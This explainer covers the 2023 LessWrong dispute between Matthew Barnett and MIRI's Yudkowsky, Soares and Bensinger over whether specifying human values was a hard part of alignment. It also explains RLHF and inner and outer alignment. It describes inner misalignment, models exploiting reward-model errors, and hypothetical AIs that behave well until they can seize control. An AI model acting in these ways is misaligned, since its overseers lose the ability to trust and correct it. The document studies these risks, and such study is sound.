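# The 2023 dispute over whether specifying human values was the hard part of AI alignment

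## The 2023 dispute and the ideas it rests on

AI alignment is the problem of building AI systems that do what people want, including systems more capable than any person. Researchers disagree about which part of the problem is hardest, and in October 2023 this led to a dispute about what some of them had claimed in the past. In *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, a post on the discussion forum LessWrong, Matthew Barnett argued that writers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) had once treated specifying human values as a hard part of alignment, and that OpenAI's language model GPT-4 showed that this was easier than they had thought. The MIRI writers replied that the hard part had always been making an AI care about human values.

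The same question could come up in any field. If researchers describe something as the hard part of their problem, and a machine then seems to do it, they may have been wrong, or they may have meant something else. Deciding between these requires reading what they wrote at the time and working out what they meant, and in this case working out what they meant is harder.

MIRI is a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded in 2000 as the Singularity Institute. It was among the first organisations to work on the dangers of smarter-than-human AI. Barnett, an AI researcher who regularly contributed to LessWrong, addressed the post to three people there: Yudkowsky, whose essays introduced many readers to the subject; Nate Soares, who became executive director in 2015; and Rob Bensinger, who worked on public communications. Barnett acknowledged that their views differ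 in detail but found them broadly alike on this topic. "The MIRI authors" below means these three.

### What a claim about the hard part is

Calling one subproblem the hard part means that it accounts for most of the difficulty, so progress elsewhere counts for little. In a passage that Barnett quotes, Soares made such a claim, saying that the "lion's share" of alignment lies in "pointing powerful cognition at anything at all", and much less of it in choosing what to point it at.

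The dispute matters to people choosing what to work on, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a good outcome needs both a correct description of what people value and a method for making an AI pursue that description, and that the two chances of success are independent. If the description has a 90% chance of success and the method 10%, the chance of getting both is 9%. Completely solving the description problem would raise that only to 10%. With the two figures swapped, the same solution would raise it from 9% to 90%. A student who believes the first set of numbers should study how training shapes an AI's goals, and one who believes the second should work on describing human values.

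The numbers also determine how much new evidence should change anyone's estimate. LessWrong writers call such a change an "update", and Barnett argues that the MIRI authors should update toward thinking alignment is somewhat easier than they did before. The size of that update, if any is warranted, depends on how much of the difficulty they had attributed to the part that GPT-4 seems to handle.

### Utility functions and the burning building

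Many of the older texts describe an AI's goal as a utility function, a rule that gives every possible outcome a number. For each action, the agent multiplies each possible outcome's number by its probability and adds up the results. It then picks the action with the highest total. The agent gives no weight to anything the rule leaves out.

Yudkowsky's *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (2007) has the best-known illustration. Your elderly mother is trapped in a burning building, and you can't go in because you are in a wheelchair. You own an Outcome Pump, a device that uses a tiny time machine to keep resetting time until an outcome you have chosen occurs. It has no mind and can't take instructions in English, so you hold up a photograph of your mother and set the device to make a reset less likely the further she gets from the centre of the building. The gas main explodes, killing her and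 throwing her body into the air. You reach for the Emergency Regret Button, but a burning beam crushes you first, because the pump also avoids any future in which you press it. If you had ruled out explosions, she would have fallen from a second-storey window and broken her neck.

The pump's setting works as a utility function with a single term, distance. The function gives a score of 30 if a firefighter carries the mother 30 metres to safety, and 100 if the explosion throws her 100 metres. Her survival doesn't affect the score. A better function would need terms for her life, her health and her state of mind. Yudkowsky extends the list to the family dog, the life of a convicted murderer and the last surviving copy of a Bach fugue.

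Barnett points out that an instruction can go wrong in two ways. It may fail to capture what you meant, or it may capture your meaning perfectly but the agent may not want to carry it out. A babysitter who hears "keep the children quiet" and gives them sleeping pills has followed a bad instruction. Another babysitter may know exactly what the parents want but spend the evening on the phone, and rewording the instruction would not help. The Outcome Pump fails in the first way, because it delivers exactly what its user entered.

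Value specification, which some writers call value identification, means producing a function that evaluates outcomes in line with human values. One point in dispute is whether the term also covers making that function the AI's goal.

### Outer and inner alignment

People now often describe the two failures with a pair of machine learning terms from *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019). MIRI helped fund the paper, and its acknowledgements list Bensinger among those who commented on drafts.

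Developers train a neural network rather than writing its behaviour line by line. They choose a training objective, a formula that scores what the network does, and a learning algorithm adjusts the network's internal numbers until the scores improve. Hubinger and colleagues asked what happens when the finished network itself searches through possible plans for the ones that do best by some objective. Nobody wrote that objective. It is whatever happened to produce good scores during training, and it may differ from the training objective.

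Outer alignment is the task of choosing a training objective that matches what the developers intend. Inner alignment is the task of getting the network's own objective to match the training objective. The paper gives a toy example of inner misalignment in which a network learns to navigate mazes and earns a point whenever it reaches a door. Every door in training happens to be red, so a network that seeks doors and one that seeks red things earn identical scores, and training cannot distinguish between them. In a new maze with blue doors and some red objects, the second network heads for the red objects, navigating as skillfully as before. The paper also draws an analogy to evolution, which selected humans for passing on their genes, yet people can decide to have no children. It warns against relying on this analogy.

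The paper defines inner alignment only for networks that run a search of their own. Later usage is looser. Barnett, in paraphrasing the MIRI position, uses the term to mean pointing an AI in the direction you want, and so do most people in the dispute.

Most of the disputed texts predate the paper, having appeared between 2007 and 2017, so to say that one of them was or was not about inner alignment is to describe it in terms its author did not yet have. The machines in those texts also differ from today's. According to Barnett's later account, people on LessWrong around 2015 commonly imagined a general AI that would receive a specific goal, often a utility function in ordinary program code, and follow it literally.

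### How developers make a model like GPT-4

Nobody gave GPT-4 a utility function of that sort. According to OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), the model first learned to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word, in a large body of text from the internet and licensed sources. OpenAI then adjusted the model with reinforcement learning from human feedback, which uses people's judgements of its answers to train it further.

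After the first stage of training, a model does little except continue text. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives the example prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was". A large model with no further training gave George W. Bush's name and then went on to the governor of Florida, gambling law and plant breeders' rights. A model that had been through the later stages gave only the name and two dates.

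The model gains most of its knowledge in the first stage. GPT-4 did about equally well before and after the human-feedback stage on the multiple-choice exams that OpenAI tried. That stage mainly changes how the model uses its knowledge.

OpenAI withheld the details of GPT-4's training, but it had published how it trained an earlier family of models. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) started from GPT-3, a text-predicting model, and hired 40 contractors. They then proceeded in three steps.

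1. The contractors wrote examples of good answers, and the model learned to imitate them. This set held about 13,000 prompts.
2. The contractors ranked several of the model's answers to the same prompt, for about 33,000 prompts. From these rankings the researchers trained a second model, the reward model, to predict which answer a person would prefer.
3. The first model answered about 31,000 further prompts with no human labels at all. The reward model scored each answer, and a learning algorithm adjusted the first model to earn higher scores.

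Developers can repeat the last two steps as the model improves, with fresh rankings of its new answers.

The reward model is normally a language model too, as *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) explains, and its purpose is to spare people from judging every answer themselves. It takes a prompt x and an answer y and returns a single number, r(x, y). In the usual formula, which statisticians call the Bradley-Terry model, the probability that a person prefers answer y to answer y′ is

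1 / (1 + e^−(r(x, y) − r(x, y′))).

Two answers with equal scores are equally likely to be chosen. If one leads by two points, it should be chosen about 88% of the time. Training adjusts the scores until these probabilities fit the choices the contractors made.

Both alignment problems arise in this procedure. Outer alignment concerns whether the reward model's scores match what people want. Inner alignment, in the loose sense, concerns whether the finished language model pursues what those scores reward or something that only correlated with high scores in training.

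Ouyang and colleagues wrote that the procedure fits a model to the "stated preferences of a specific group of people", mostly their contractors and researchers, and they did not equate these preferences with human values in general. Lambert notes that the reward is at best a stand-in for the real aim, and a model trained too hard against it can raise its score while its answers get worse. Developers therefore limit optimisation pressure, which is how hard a system searches for whatever scores highly. The harder it searches, the more it can exploit mistakes in the score.

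Within those limits, the method worked well. About 85% of the time, the contractors preferred the answers of the largest model Ouyang and colleagues trained this way to those of plain GPT-3. When OpenAI asked raters to judge answers by what the user would have wanted, the raters preferred GPT-4 to its predecessor, GPT-3.5, on 70.2% of 5,214 prompts.

Human feedback is now only one part of the training that follows text prediction. Lambert describes a newer method that rewards a model for answers a computer can check, such as the solution to a mathematical problem. Training on those tasks doesn't require a model of human preferences to score the answers.

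### Timeline

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 20 April 2023 | Barnett posts the core of the argument as a short-form comment on LessWrong. |
| 5 October 2023 | The full post replaces the comment. Yudkowsky, Soares and Bensinger reply in the discussion below it. |
| May 2024 | Yudkowsky adds a note to the top of *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*, saying that people are misrepresenting the essay. |
| October 2024 | A further exchange takes place in the comments under that essay, about what a perfect judge of outcomes would contribute to alignment. |
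| Winter 2024–25 | Barnett and other readers look back on the post. LessWrong publishes the voting results of its review of 2023 on 6 February 2025. |

Neither side changed its position much in that time. In a later short-form comment, Barnett described a year of conversations in which both sides kept repeating the same points. Reviewing the post, Barnett stood by its content but regretted careless wording that had predictably led readers to misunderstand it. Another reviewer thought the whole community, not only MIRI, had changed its mind between about 2007 and 2023. Seth Herd, who also reviewed the post, called it "extremely important but not well executed". Herd thought it had raised perhaps the most important open question, why some people who think about alignment find it very difficult and others fairly easy, but that the discussion had made essentially no progress on that question.

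## Barnett's case that specifying values proved easier than expected

Barnett opens *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* by clarifying that he is not saying MIRI expected AI systems to misunderstand human values. In its strongest form, the argument has five steps.

1. The MIRI authors never said that an advanced AI would fail to understand human values. They said that getting it to care about them would be a further difficulty.
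2. Specifying human values is a different task from building an AI that understands them. A specification is a function whose verdicts people can call up and read, while an AI may keep what it understands to itself.
3. The MIRI authors described specification as hard, and as an important part of alignment.
4. GPT-4 tells good outcomes from bad ones nearly as well as an ordinary person does, and it generally does what its users mean.
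5. So at least one part of alignment is easier than the MIRI authors thought, and they should become somewhat more optimistic.

The first two premises define the claim, and the argument depends mainly on the third and fourth. The third is that the MIRI authors thought specifying values was hard, which Barnett supports mainly with MIRI talks and papers from 2016 and 2017. If they never thought so, GPT-4's success at it gives them no reason to change their minds. The fourth is that GPT-4 is in fact good at it, and here Barnett relies on his own assessment of the model. Without that premise, there is no success to explain.

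### Understanding values and specifying them

Barnett requires only that the function's ratings of outcomes match ordinary people's judgments fairly well. An AI that merely understands human values doesn't provide such a function, because it might lie or stay silent when asked. Similarly, an accountant who knows where a company's money went doesn't help the auditors if she refuses to talk.

The difference matters to a programmer. If a household robot has three possible plans for tidying a room, its software can call a function to score each plan and then carry out the one that scores highest. It can't do that with knowledge that an AI has but never outputs.

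Barnett's function is a language model that people question in plain English. When he posted the first version of the argument in April 2023, one commenter objected that an AI's grasp of human values might consist of 4,000 unlabelled nodes that nobody could find among a trillion. Barnett replied that nobody has to find them, since anyone can ask GPT-4 what to do and read the answer. "Legible" therefore describes the model's answers, while the computation behind them remains as hard to read as in any large neural network.

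This makes the function depend on the model's honesty. Lauro Langosco, another commenter, took Barnett to be saying that MIRI had thought it hard to build an AI that both understands human values and reports them truthfully. Langosco had never seen MIRI say so. Barnett answered that MIRI needn't have made that exact claim, because it had said specification would be hard. His answer works only if the older texts used "specification" to mean something a truthful question-answering model would provide.

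Many readers missed the distinction. Barnett later added a paragraph to clarify it, though he pointed out that the version the MIRI authors answered already included essentially the same point.

Barnett also guesses that specification had looked so hard because MIRI expected AI to master natural language only just before it reached human-level general intelligence, too late for anyone to use that mastery for alignment. He quotes Bensinger acknowledging that he and Yudkowsky had not predicted GPT-4's level of language ability so early. Martin Randall, a commenter who thought the post identified a real change, gave a similar account. He said that in 2007 people assumed a superintelligence could work out human values, but an unaligned one would kill everybody before that helped. They didn't know whether anyone could extract an approximate version of those values with tools that were safe to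 use, and he considered GPT-4 such a tool. On this account, the good news is that AI systems became able to judge outcomes while they were still too weak to be dangerous.

### Linch's summary

At the top of the post, Barnett links to a summary by a commenter called Linch and says he largely agrees with it. Linch starts with how uncertain people should have been in 2000 about the complexity of human values. The possibilities ranged from values that a short mathematical statement might capture to values that might require simulating many people in endless moral discussion, where one small mistake would ruin the result.

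If someone in 2000 had learned that a 100-line program could specify human values perfectly, they should have concluded that human values were less complex than they had thought. Alignment would then have looked easier, though it would still have required getting an AI to pursue what the program describes rather than something else that fits its training.

Linch argued that by 2023 people had such a program, though it was part of GPT-4's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, rather than 100 lines of code. It was also imperfect, and Linch put its grasp of human values at roughly the 85th percentile of people.

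The first allowance is large. Another commenter pointed out that Yudkowsky had traced human values to the human genome, and estimated that GPT-4 is about 1,000 times bigger than the genome. Anyone who believed Yudkowsky would therefore expect human values to fit easily inside GPT-4, but would be surprised if a very small model captured them.

This is a good objection to the idea that GPT-4 showed human values to be simple, but Barnett replied that simplicity had never been his main point. He cares that developers now have an explicit representation of human values that they can compute easily and use in training. The representation can be enormous, as long as people can afford to run it.

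### What Barnett concedes

Barnett claims progress on one part of alignment and accepts that other parts remain unsolved. In a comment under *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, he wrote that he had avoided arguing that alignment is easy, partly because he didn't think anyone had solved inner alignment, which he said seemed to be the "hard part". He thought a complete solution would probably require at least solving mechanistic interpretability, which means working out what a neural network's internal computations do, and he didn't think the field was close.

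By 2023, Barnett and the MIRI authors largely agreed on what the main remaining difficulty was. They disagreed about whether MIRI had once considered a second part of the problem hard too, and about how much the progress on that part should change anyone's outlook.

Barnett named further problems elsewhere in the discussion, including scalable oversight, which means supervising AI systems whose work is too advanced for people to judge unaided. A specification no better than human judgement may contain odd errors, and these could become serious if a powerful system optimised for it to the extreme. Developers would also have to keep catastrophic bugs out of their systems, and values might drift as cultures change. Even so, he expected millions of human-level AIs with the right values to help a lot with oversight.

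Barnett also set aside the fragility of value, the claim that leaving out or distorting a small part of human values can lose most of what matters. He acknowledged that an AI that shared every human value except the objection to murder could still be catastrophic. Randall estimated that Barnett's argument addressed about half of one of the 43 reasons Yudkowsky had published for expecting advanced AI to be lethal.

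### Why ordinary human judgement is the bar

Barnett defends the standard of "about as good as humans" mainly by drawing on MIRI's own writing, though it may seem low for a machine that could one day be far more powerful than any person. *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* treats the terms missing from the wish as judgements that the wisher would make and already has in their brain. People don't need unusual moral insight to see, for example, that an explosion is a bad way to get someone out of a house.

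The same is true of an example that Soares took from the film *Fantasia*, in which Mickey Mouse enchants a broom to fill a cauldron and the broom floods the room. Barnett asked why Soares would tell that story if the real difficulty was to give the broom superhuman moral judgement.

Yudkowsky had also proposed a much higher target, coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), which is what humanity would want if it knew more and had thought longer. Barnett reads CEV as something to hope for once people have solved all of alignment, not as the minimum for survival. He cites Yudkowsky's later explanation that "difficult" referred to getting an AI that refrains from killing everyone, which current methods could not reliably produce, and not to getting one with perfect goals.

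Barnett added two arguments in his replies to commenters. Yudkowsky had said he would prefer people to try enhancing human intelligence, or uploading alignment researchers onto computers, before building an artificial general intelligence from scratch. Those enhanced or uploaded people would not have superhuman moral judgement, so Yudkowsky apparently thought ordinary morals gave humanity some chance. Barnett also argued that common-sense morality includes caution, so an AI that followed it would avoid drastic and irreversible actions and would work out with people what kind of future to build.

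The second argument depends on ordinary morality still giving good guidance to something with extraordinary power. A commenter called Vaniver doubted this, noting that being a good neighbour doesn't make someone a good judge or general.

Barnett predicted that AI systems would soon distinguish valuable outcomes from worthless ones about as reliably as people do, and said he might be interested in making the prediction precise and betting on it with anyone who doubted it. One commenter disagreed outright and expected progress to resemble that of self-driving cars, where it is far easier to be mostly right most of the time than to reliably avoid mistakes.

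Barnett also pressed Soares to name something people can do that models would still be unable to do by, say, 2028. Soares eventually described a much harder task, in which a model trained only on text from before 1990 would have to come up with something like CEV when asked what superintelligent machines should do. Soares said this tested the relevant ability only tangentially. Most people couldn't do the task either, so it gave Barnett no way to settle a bet about ordinary judgement.

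### How the argument changed

Barnett restated the argument several times, and the evidence he drew from language models changed along the way.

| Date | Barnett's claim | Ability it relies on |
|---|---|---|
| April 2023 | Asking GPT-4 which outcomes are valuable gives a good approximation of human values. | Judging outcomes |
| October 2023 | GPT-4 can identify good outcomes, and it also carries out what users intend. | Both |
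| December 2023 | A robot that cleaned a room safely and sensibly would solve much of what people had called the problem. | Doing what people mean |
| October 2024 | A function that rates outcomes would give an AI something simple to care about. | Judging outcomes |
| Winter 2024–25 | Language models usually follow instructions as intended and don't take them too literally. | Doing what people mean |

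In December 2023, Barnett imagined that someone would build a robot between 2024 and 2029 that could clean a room well, break no vases, respect basic moral norms and let people shut it down at any time. He compared this example with a 2019 blog post in which Rohin Shah and Dmitrii Krasheninnikov had used household robots to show how easily a designer can leave something important out of a reward. Barnett argued that anyone who took the post at face value should say that such a robot had solved a substantial part of the problem. He predicted that many people on LessWrong would instead say that nobody had ever considered this the hard part.

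One researcher, who had written about alignment since 2014, replied that they had long expected AI systems to predict what people would approve of well before becoming dangerous. They had worried more about plans too sophisticated for people to understand, and about systems that behave well only until they can seize control. Another commenter quoted an earlier discussion in which someone warned that methods for housecleaning robots might stop helping long before AI reached superintelligence. Barnett agreed that some people deserved credit for seeing this coming, but he thought that whatever made a robot meet his full description would probably keep working reasonably far beyond human intelligence.

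In October 2024 Barnett returned to the function to explain how the complexity of human values mattered for alignment. Yudkowsky presumably stressed complexity because it is harder to get an AI to care about something complex than about something simple. But if people have a reliable function that takes a state of the world and returns a number for how good it is, the AI needs to care only about maximising that function. A reference to a function can be short however complicated the function is, just as a thousand-page book can have a shelf mark of a few characters. Yudkowsky disputed that anyone could so easily get an AI to care about maximising such a function.

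A year after the post, Barnett wrote a retrospective that he considered a much clearer presentation of one of his main ideas. In it, he left out the function and contrasted the literal-minded AI of the older discussions, which would obey "make as many paperclips as you can" whatever the harm, with current language models, which usually do what the user meant. He regretted his careless wording and thought it had been a mistake to frame the original post so narrowly as a response to MIRI's way of putting the problem.

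### Judging outcomes and doing what people mean

These are separate abilities. A model could rate every outcome correctly and never act on its ratings. A satnav can guide a driver to her destination but has no way to assess whether the trip is a good idea.

Doing what a user means can also conflict with producing good outcomes. If a user asks for help poisoning a neighbour, helping leads to a worse outcome than refusing. A model that refuses is following a judgement about outcomes, or at least a rule against causing harm, rather than the user's intention.

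Barnett's 2023 argument depends on judging outcomes. He defines a specification in premise 2 as something that rates outcomes, and in premise 3 he attributes to MIRI the view that producing one is hard. For premise 4, he therefore has to show that a model rates outcomes well. GPT-4's ability to follow instructions sensibly supports this only indirectly. It requires the model to consider the user's unstated wishes, but that doesn't guarantee the model will judge well any outcome someone describes to it.

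In this narrow version of his argument, Barnett doesn't claim that GPT-4 cares about human values, so the MIRI authors can't refute it by saying that GPT-4 doesn't care about them. But they can still ask how much a function of this kind would help.

A more ambitious argument rests on AI systems doing what people mean. A system that carries out its users' intentions is already acting on something like the right goal, so its behaviour is evidence about more than whether values can be specified. Early in the discussion of *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, one commenter called this the stronger part of Barnett's case. It is also easier to challenge, because a system too weak to do much harm may behave well for reasons that would not hold in a more powerful one.

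In a later exchange, Barnett expected models to become significantly better at pursuing goals on their own over the next few years while remaining about as corrigible, meaning willing to accept correction and shutdown, as they already were. He thought this would probably hold for models trained with 10 to 1,000 times more computing power.

If the ability that matters is judging outcomes, the historical claim to check is that MIRI said it was hard to write down a function that matches human judgement. If it is doing what people mean, the claim is that MIRI expected a general AI to follow instructions so literally that the results would be disastrous. Someone could have held either view without the other, so the retrospective can't simply replace the original post's argument.

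### What would test the fourth premise

Barnett gives no figures for either ability, and premise 4 is partly a forecast. He describes GPT-4 as approaching an average human and as probably on the way to an adequate solution, but doesn't claim that it already matches people. In the April 2023 discussion, he said that it was probably not yet at human level in offering ethical advice, but that a later model soon would be.

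Raters in OpenAI's comparison preferred GPT-4 to GPT-3.5, which is some evidence that GPT-4 is better at doing what people mean. The comparison doesn't measure how often GPT-4 gets the user's meaning right or how a competent human assistant would have done on the same prompts.

A test of how well a model judges outcomes needs a human baseline. Researchers would give the same cases to the model and to a group of people, then compare how often the model agrees with a person with how often people agree with each other. Suppose each case has two possible verdicts and 90% of people choose the same one. Two people picked at random will agree 82% of the time, because 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82. A model that always gives the majority verdict will agree with a randomly chosen person 90% of the time.

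A model could pass Barnett's test, and even seem better than the average person, just by learning the most common opinion. That would be enough for Barnett, who asks only for ordinary judgement. But a high average score can hide rare, serious mistakes, which is the worry behind the comparison with self-driving cars. A model that agreed with the majority on 99 everyday cases and approved of an atrocity in the hundredth would still score very well.

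The result would also depend on whom the researchers asked. A model trained on judgements from one small group, such as Ouyang and colleagues' contractors, could match that group closely but match people in another country less well. "Ordinary human judgement" would then refer to several standards, and Barnett would need to choose among them or combine them.

Barnett's function is also supposed to give an outcome the same rating however it is described. Suppose a plan will save exactly 200 of 600 people in danger. A model that approves when it reads that 200 people will live, but objects when it reads that 400 will die, has given one outcome two different ratings. People can be inconsistent in this way too, so a human-level standard allows for some of it. A useful test would compare how often a change in wording alone changes the model's verdict with how often it changes people's.

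Even a good result in such a test would cover only outcomes described in words. Barnett acknowledged this limit and expected models that handle images and other kinds of input to reduce it. David Scott Krueger, another commenter, was less sure, because a robot has to keep recognising what counts as a person even if technology radically changes what people are like. A robot also has far more ways to act than a chatbot, so a small difference between its values and ours could do more damage. Linch expected the gap between text and the wider world to be fairly small, at least for human values, and was sceptical of the idea that words are only a shadow of human thought.

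## The MIRI authors' reply that the hard part was making an AI care

Yudkowsky, Soares and Bensinger replied in the comments under Barnett's post, and all three thought he had misread them. They agreed that an advanced AI would understand human values and that the hard part was making it care about them. They differed on where specifying values fitted into the problem, and therefore on what evidence would prove them wrong.

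### Yudkowsky on prediction and preference

Yudkowsky wrote that since 1996 he had never thought a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any person, would struggle to predict what people would give a thumbs-up or a thumbs-down. He separates an AI's beliefs from its preferences, meaning what it tries to bring about. In his view, making the beliefs accurate is straightforward in theory, however much work it takes in practice, but shaping the preferences is hard even in theory.

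He likens this to the philosopher David Hume's distinction between "is" and "ought". You can't work out how the world ought to be from facts about how it is alone. Similarly, an AI could know everything people want without wanting any of it.

Yudkowsky said he had written so much about the complexity of human values, even though a superintelligence could learn them, because people have to get those values into the AI's preferences, and a complicated thing is harder to put there than a simple one. He contrasted human values with a single bit, the answer to one yes-or-no question. If an AI's goals were set at random, one yes-or-no setting would be right half the time, but 20 independent settings would all be right only about once in a million tries. Training doesn't set goals at random like this, but the example shows why complexity matters if nobody can control the result.

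A commenter under *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* later gave a more detailed argument of this type, which is slightly simplified below.

1. People who try to write down what they want by hand fail, because what they want is complex.
2. Whatever process produces an AI also gives it values, and that process makes some values more likely than others.
3. Nobody knows how to steer the process towards a particular set of values.
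4. Without steering, complex values are less likely to come out than simple ones.
5. An AI is therefore unlikely to end up with human values unless someone learns how to steer.

Someone who thinks current training methods already steer a model's values well enough will reject step 3. Showing that a model can describe human values accurately isn't enough to refute that step.

Yudkowsky compared progress on prediction to better ball bearings for a perpetual motion machine. Such a machine would benefit from low-friction bearings, and engineers can steadily improve them. But the laws of physics rule the machine out, so better bearings should give its inventor little extra hope. Similarly, an AI has to represent human values somewhere before it can pursue them, but Yudkowsky thought that progress on representing them did little to solve the main problem.

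The comparison to perpetual motion overstates Yudkowsky's case in one respect. Perpetual motion is impossible, so even perfect bearings leave the chance of success at zero. Yudkowsky calls alignment lethally difficult with current techniques, not impossible. Progress on a necessary part of a difficult project should raise its chances at least a little, and his wording allows for a small gain.

Yudkowsky acknowledged that nobody at MIRI had expected GPT-4. He said it is easier to predict where a technology will end up than what will appear along the way. He and his colleagues therefore hadn't worded their explanations to prevent the misreadings that arose after GPT-4. He also thought that machine learning researchers, who work very hard to make a model's predictions accurate, felt belittled when he classed prediction as the easy part. He wished he had an archive of his old conversations so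 he could find where he had distinguished prediction from preference.

### How small a share Soares gave to choosing the goal

Soares began with his own paper on value learning, which Barnett had quoted. In its abstract, he had written that a machine able to understand its designers' intentions "would not necessarily act as intended". Soares took this as evidence that he wasn't rewriting his views with hindsight. He added that he hadn't chosen the name "value learning" and might have applied it to a different problem than other people had in mind.

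Soares then tried to work out what Barnett was claiming. One guess was that Barnett thought Soares had expected AI systems to struggle with practical questions, such as what to do when Alice is in labour and your car has a flat tyre. Soares dropped this guess because it was again a claim about understanding, which Barnett had said he wasn't making. His next guess was that Barnett meant values had proved much easier to extract from human data than Soares once thought, which made it easier to pick a goal worth pursuing. Barnett said this was the closest to his view.

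In that attempt, Soares put picking the goal at less than 20% of the alignment problem. In *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, Barnett's admittedly rough sketch of the MIRI position had given 99% of the problem to pointing an AI in a chosen direction and 1% to choosing the direction. The difference matters because Barnett asked only for somewhat more optimism. Solving close to 20% of the problem would be modest but real progress, whereas solving 1% would hardly change anyone's outlook.

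Soares didn't accept that GPT-4 had solved even this smaller part, because answering moral questions as well as a person doesn't amount to finding something "robustly worth optimizing for". He thought most of the remaining difficulty lies in aiming an AI at anything at all, much as a driver whose steering wheel isn't connected to the wheels can't steer to any destination, however well chosen.

Soares also explained why he had so often talked about the smaller part. To show people that choosing a goal was a problem at all, he generally started with how fragile human values are, because most audiences needed that step first. A later step was indirection, which means telling an AI to pursue whatever some person or process would judge good, instead of describing the good directly. The next was the advice to aim first for a small but decisive task. He guessed that indirection was probably the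 right general answer to how to describe goodness to a computer, although the details would still be difficult.

If he taught the subject that way, the amount he wrote about fragile values is a poor guide to how much of the difficulty he attributed to them. But it also confirms that he presented choosing the goal as a real problem, which is part of what Barnett said he believed.

In an exchange that Barnett quotes in a footnote, Soares also conceded that one possible argument doesn't apply to language models, namely that humanity would be completely foreign to an AI that had grown up with very little exposure to people. But he didn't particularly recall anyone making that argument. He remembered people saying that an AI could learn about human values by reading Wikipedia and observing some humans, and that the hard bit was making it care.

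### What Bensinger meant by value specification

Bensinger went through Barnett's quotations one by one. He thought readers who suspected his colleagues of revising their history would find this more convincing than hearing them repeat that their views hadn't changed. At first he couldn't see the distinction Barnett was drawing. He asked whether an AI's understanding of something doesn't more or less imply that it can tell it apart from everything else.

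Barnett repeated his distinction between an AI's private understanding and a function that people can consult. Bensinger rejected the clarified claim. He didn't think MIRI had "ever considered this an important part of the alignment problem", or that people there expected such a function to solve much of it. He asked what people would gain by consulting an AI about what is good, since they can already ask one another.

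Bensinger's reply is the most direct of the three. He rejected the premise Barnett's argument depends on, that MIRI had thought such a function both hard to produce and important. Yudkowsky's main point was that a superintelligence would predict people well, which Barnett had never disputed.

Bensinger also explained that in 2014 MIRI reluctantly settled on "value specification" as a name for whatever remains of alignment once people can get an AI to reliably maximise diamonds. Diamonds are a deliberately simple goal, and a developer who could make an AI pursue them reliably would have solved the problem of aiming it. The rest seemed to MIRI "a smallish but nontrivial part of the problem". He suspected that MIRI's use of the term had been needlessly confusing, and suggested the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term "value loading" as a possible replacement.

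His definition helps Barnett in one way. It sets aside the problem of reliably aiming an AI at a simple goal, and much of what remains is the problem of replacing diamonds with something people want, which is close to the part Barnett says has become easier. On this reading, they disagree less about whether value specification was a separate problem than about how large it was and whether a function people can consult would do much to solve it.

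Bensinger conceded the mistaken forecast about language that Barnett quotes. He also conceded that the story of the broom filling the cauldron might not be very useful, since it had confused people, and that future examples might need to state that the AI understands English. He had meant the story to show that even a small task is hard to turn into a goal that an AI can pursue to the limit without serious side effects.

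Bensinger also criticized his own essay *The genie knows, but doesn't care*, whose title had become a slogan for the MIRI position. Barnett had argued that the genie in it cares too much about the exact goal its programmers wrote and doesn't care what they intended. Bensinger agreed with this reading. At the time, he would have endorsed the claim that a young AI won't share your values by default even if it understands them, but he recalled never making that point explicitly in the essay. Some of the essay's claims now seemed to him false or confusingly written. He had written it before he worked at MIRI, soon after he started learning about the subject.

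Bensinger made his most important concession in an exchange with Tor Økland Barstad, a commenter who had long been puzzled by MIRI's examples, which he thought focused disproportionately on choosing the right goal rather than on getting an AI to adopt it. Bensinger replied that in retrospect MIRI should have been more explicit about the importance of inner alignment. He said MIRI had left it out of its introduction to corrigibility because it wasn't needed to illustrate the problem or to show where the researchers had got stuck. Even a careful reader of that introduction could therefore have come away with Barnett's impression.

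### Why the two sides missed each other

Barnett later complained in a comment that all three had read him as saying MIRI thought AI systems wouldn't understand human values, an interpretation he had explicitly rejected in the post. Readers had still voted the replies up heavily, which made him pessimistic about nuanced conversation on LessWrong. He told Yudkowsky that he thought the reply seemed to be aimed at "a stock character" representing everyone who had made similar arguments to Yudkowsky before. Barnett sympathised, because he had seen many people misrepresent Yudkowsky on social media.

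Barnett's complaint is fair about the first round of replies, but not about the whole discussion. Soares eventually stated a version of the argument that Barnett accepted, and Bensinger answered the claim about a usable function once he understood it.

Part of the trouble was that Barnett's argument closely resembles the one he rejected. Both begin with GPT-4's good answers to questions about values and end with advice to MIRI to become more optimistic. They differ only in what MIRI is said to have thought difficult. In the cruder version it was understanding human values, and in Barnett's it was producing a function that people could consult about them. A quick reader who already knew the cruder version could easily miss the change.

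A commenter called TekhneMakre thought Yudkowsky had overlooked Barnett's distinction, but admitted to having glazed over the same passage. TekhneMakre explained that other sentences in the post sounded as if Barnett hadn't grasped why complexity mattered to MIRI, so it was natural to discount the places where Barnett denied making that mistake. Barnett had added the passage after the replies to clarify the post, but TekhneMakre said the same comments applied to the original wording.

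Langosco had also misread the post at first. He agreed that many replies left out Barnett's point about a model being willing to answer honestly, but he didn't see why honesty mattered to the argument or think the replies had misrepresented Barnett very badly. When Langosco summarized Barnett's claim, another commenter took it to be about understanding alone, and Langosco had to add brackets to show that he meant the combination of understanding and honesty.

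Yudkowsky kept returning to what a superintelligence could predict, while Barnett was writing about GPT-4. One commenter told Yudkowsky that everyone agreed he had expected a superintelligence to understand people, and that the dispute was about what AI systems could do before that point. Yudkowsky's distinction concerns what is hard in principle, so it is little help in predicting when each ability will arrive. Barnett's good news is partly about timing, so a person could accept everything Yudkowsky says about superintelligence and still find Barnett's news encouraging.

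A reply from the MIRI side found some encouragement in language models, though for a different reason. If such models end up at the centre of advanced AI, people might be able to make sentences in human language an essential part of its thinking. The writer considered this only a small gain and thought deep learning had made the outlook much worse, because nobody can easily tell what is going on inside the systems it produces.

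Another source of confusion was the phrase "human values". A commenter who had read the whole discussion thought Barnett meant what you learn by asking people what they value and what they would do in various situations. The MIRI authors meant something closer to CEV, Yudkowsky's idealised target. GPT-4 is plainly relevant evidence about values in Barnett's sense, but a model could match most people's answers and still be far from the target the MIRI authors had in mind.

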